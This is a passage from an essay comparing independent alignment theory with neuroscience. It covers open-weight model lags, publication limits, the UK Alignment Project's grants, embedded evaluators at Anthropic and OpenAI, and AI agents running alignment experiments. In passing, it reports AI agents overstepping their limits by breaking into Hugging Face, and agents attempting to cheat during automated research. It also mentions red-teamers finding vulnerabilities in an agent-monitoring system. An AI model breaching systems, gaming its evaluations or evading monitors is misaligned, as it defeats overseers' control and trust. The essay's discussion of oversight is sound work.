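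The difference is about 8 points on Epoch's index of capabilities, which combines many tests. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scored 151.6. OpenAI's closed GPT-5.5 came out three days later and scored 158.2. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which was already five months old, had scored 153.5. These scores are uncertain, and Epoch's ranges for Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.5 overlap.

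The lag also depends on the skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months for cyber tasks, as of October 2026.

Four months is a short wait compared with neuroscience, where outside theorists waited four years for the Allen Brain Observatory's first recordings. A downloaded model is also more useful than a downloaded recording, because a theorist with the weights can give the model any input, switch off any unit and run it again, whereas a recording covers only the experiments somebody else chose. These differences strongly favour independent groups.

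This advantage could reverse if developers stopped publishing weights or the lag grew. It could also reverse if a dangerous behaviour appeared only in the most advanced models, or depended on how one company trains them, in which case an open model with the same score might not show it. Open weights also don't necessarily come with the training data or with checkpoints, the copies a developer saves during training. Timaeus, whose theory concerns changes during training, trained its own small model to get a full set of checkpoints. A theorist who wanted to follow a frontier model through its training would need a company's help.

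### Permission to publish

Humphries complained that neuroscientists hold back data. AI companies also have a reason to hold back results, because a rival could learn from a paper how the company trains its models.

According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Anthropic and OpenAI also sought significant control over outside reviewers' reports because they feared losing trade secrets. Employees presumably have less bargaining power than an outside organisation.

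A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 raised a related worry about whether employees can speak freely. The company dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. In CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), Balesni says former colleagues are afraid to speak. This is weak evidence about theorists' freedom to publish, because he was reporting other people's fears and the dispute was not about research papers.

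The risk still gives independent groups an advantage, particularly when results are unwelcome. A company could remove much of this advantage by giving its theorists a written right to publish, with narrow exceptions for trade secrets and dangerous details.

### Less time than neuroscience had

Neuroscientists could take 50 years to follow up Rayleigh's theory of hearing, but alignment theorists may have only a few years. Christiano himself doubts that ARC will reach its most ambitious goals in time.

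A short deadline favours theorists who already work beside the people who will use their ideas, since researchers in Paris who became neighbours took years to start publishing more together. It also counts against building new institutions. Suppose, for illustration, that useful results have to arrive within five years and a new group needs two years to hire its staff. The group would have only three years left for research. But a short deadline is no reason to close an existing group, and a theorist who moved from ARC to a lab would lose time too.

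More time would shift the balance back towards independent groups. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in September 2026 for slower development of advanced models, which would allow more time. Evidence that today's methods are about to fail would also favour independent groups, because it would strengthen Christiano's case for a fallback.

### Public money for outside researchers

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) runs the Alignment Project, a fund for researchers outside the AI companies. AISI launched it in July 2025 with over £15 million (AISI, *Announcing the Alignment Project*, 2025). By February 2026 the total was more than £27 million, including about £5.6 million from OpenAI and a further sum from Microsoft (Capacity, *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project*, 2026).

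The first round supported over 60 projects with grants of £50,000 to £1 million, averaging roughly £450,000. Grant holders can also get computing time and advice from AISI's alignment researchers. The advisers give an isolated theorist somebody to talk to, as the Sloan-Swartz summer meetings did.

The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* funds researchers without employing them, as the Sloan-Swartz fellowships did, but it does not place theorists in the laboratory. It offers credits for running models on a developer's servers. Such credits normally let researchers send questions to a closed model but not look inside it, so those working on a theory about weights still have to use open models.

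OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services contribute to the project, alongside governments and charities. OpenAI's share is about a fifth, so it could leave without ending the project, and its influence over any one grant should be small.

The comparison is weakest on continuity of funding. The Gatsby Unit's founders knew they had ten years of money, but researchers who planned to apply to the Alignment Project's second round have no date for it. In an earlier version of *Our priority research areas*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) expected applications to reopen in summer 2026. They are now closed, and AISI considers a similar round unlikely in 2026, though it expects to run other academic grant programmes.

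### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, Amodei promised to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same and spoke of "employee-like access".

Anthropic began embedded assessments in October with METR, a non-profit that started as a team at ARC. OpenAI followed on 16 November, and its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The table compares the terms for one team at each company.

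| Terms | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people, for four months |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, but not customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Selected models and checkpoints, with related training data, test results and monitoring systems |
| What the company can remove | Narrowly defined details, though METR can object in public | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable |

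OpenAI's terms are stricter about conversations. Apollo may talk freely only with employees OpenAI has approved. It can publish what those employees say only if OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that this kind of work has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the arrangement falls short of Altman's promise.

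Evaluators' financial ties to labs are another difficulty. METR accepts no payment for such work, according to its *Featured Research*, although companies have given it access and free use of their models. Anthropic pays its first named evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, and the two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that nobody with other significant business with a lab should evaluate it.

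Evaluators check whether a company's claims about its models are true, while theorists try to explain how such models work or how to align them. Apollo, for example, will test four claims, including that OpenAI's models have not tried to subvert safeguards during internal use.

The evaluators show that a company can admit outsiders without employing them, and even limited access can produce results quickly. One person from METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety group, spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents and found several new vulnerabilities, according to METR.

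A visiting theorist would need different terms. ARC's kind of analysis requires access to the architecture, which Anthropic withholds from METR. Four months would also be short for theoretical work, and the theorist would need to be free to drop the agreed question for a better one.

### Machines that run the experiments

AI systems can now do part of an alignment researcher's job. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had Claude try to fix ten kinds of bad behaviour in other models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Claude read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model, tested it and tried again. A second AI checked each method against the rules before Claude ran it.

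The team measured how much of the distance to a perfect score each method closed:

gap closed = (score after − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

On deception, Claude closed an average of 85% of the gap, while six experienced researchers averaged 20%. For a model that starts at 60 out of 100 (an invented score), closing 85% of the gap means reaching 94. The comparison favors Claude, because it made more than 150 attempts in one run and the humans could not revise their proposals after seeing a result. Claude's best method for deception did only 20% better than the best human one, a much smaller lead than in the averages.

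Claude's methods also worked on some tests it had not seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. In another trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked for 60 hours on an early checkpoint of a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8. It closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released.

Anthropic, which sells Claude, produced these results and acknowledges their limits. The failures were narrow, and nobody checked whether the improvements would last through extensive further training on other tasks. A monitor, itself a version of Claude, found attempts to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 records of the agents' work and may have missed others.

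For now, AI seems to be adding experimenters faster than theorists. Claude was doing an experimenter's work, because every attempt was scored. It was less inventive as a theorist, and 98% of its proposals on sycophancy used the same published technique. Agents may get further with theorems, since a program such as Lean can check a proof, but they can't use a benchmark to find out which theorem would matter for safety.

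The field may need more experimenters. Wen, Qiu and colleagues write in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an earlier study from Anthropic, that alignment has far more promising directions than people to pursue them. If so, a theorist in a small independent group gains the most from agents, because a lab already has engineers to test ideas. Anthropic has released the software that runs its agents, so outsiders can use it on open models. But agents need computing power, and only an insider could have run the trial on the unreleased checkpoint. Independent groups will benefit fully only if funders pay for the computing and companies share checkpoints.

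Neuroscientists are bringing in the same kind of help. Anthropic (2026) announced partnerships with HHMI and the Allen Institute in February. At Janelia, the partners plan to build AI agents that combine experimental knowledge, instruments and analysis software. At the Allen Institute, agents will label and organise data, classify brain cells, look for patterns and design DNA. Andrew Hickl, the institute's chief technology officer, says the difficulty with good ideas is "having the capacity to explore them" rather than finding them. Wen and colleagues say much the same of alignment. These are still plans, announced by people who want the partnerships to succeed.

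AI agents will probably speed up neuroscience less than alignment. Suppose, for illustration, that a study needs a year to train mice and record from them, then six months for analysis. If agents cut the analysis to a day, the study still takes about a year, so they save only a third of the time. An alignment experiment run entirely on computers has no such fixed wait, although training a large model is also slow and expensive.

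Because animal experiments still limit how fast research can go, choosing the right ones matters more. In *Anthropic announces partnerships with Allen Institute and Howard Hughes Medical Institute* (Goldman, 2026), Jonah Cool, who leads Anthropic's life-science partnerships, says that scientists may want to run 100 experiments but have money for ten. He wants Claude to help choose the ten, and later to help form the hypotheses. Phillips would call that "Figure 1" theory, and Janelia advertised for the same work when it hired its Theory Fellows.
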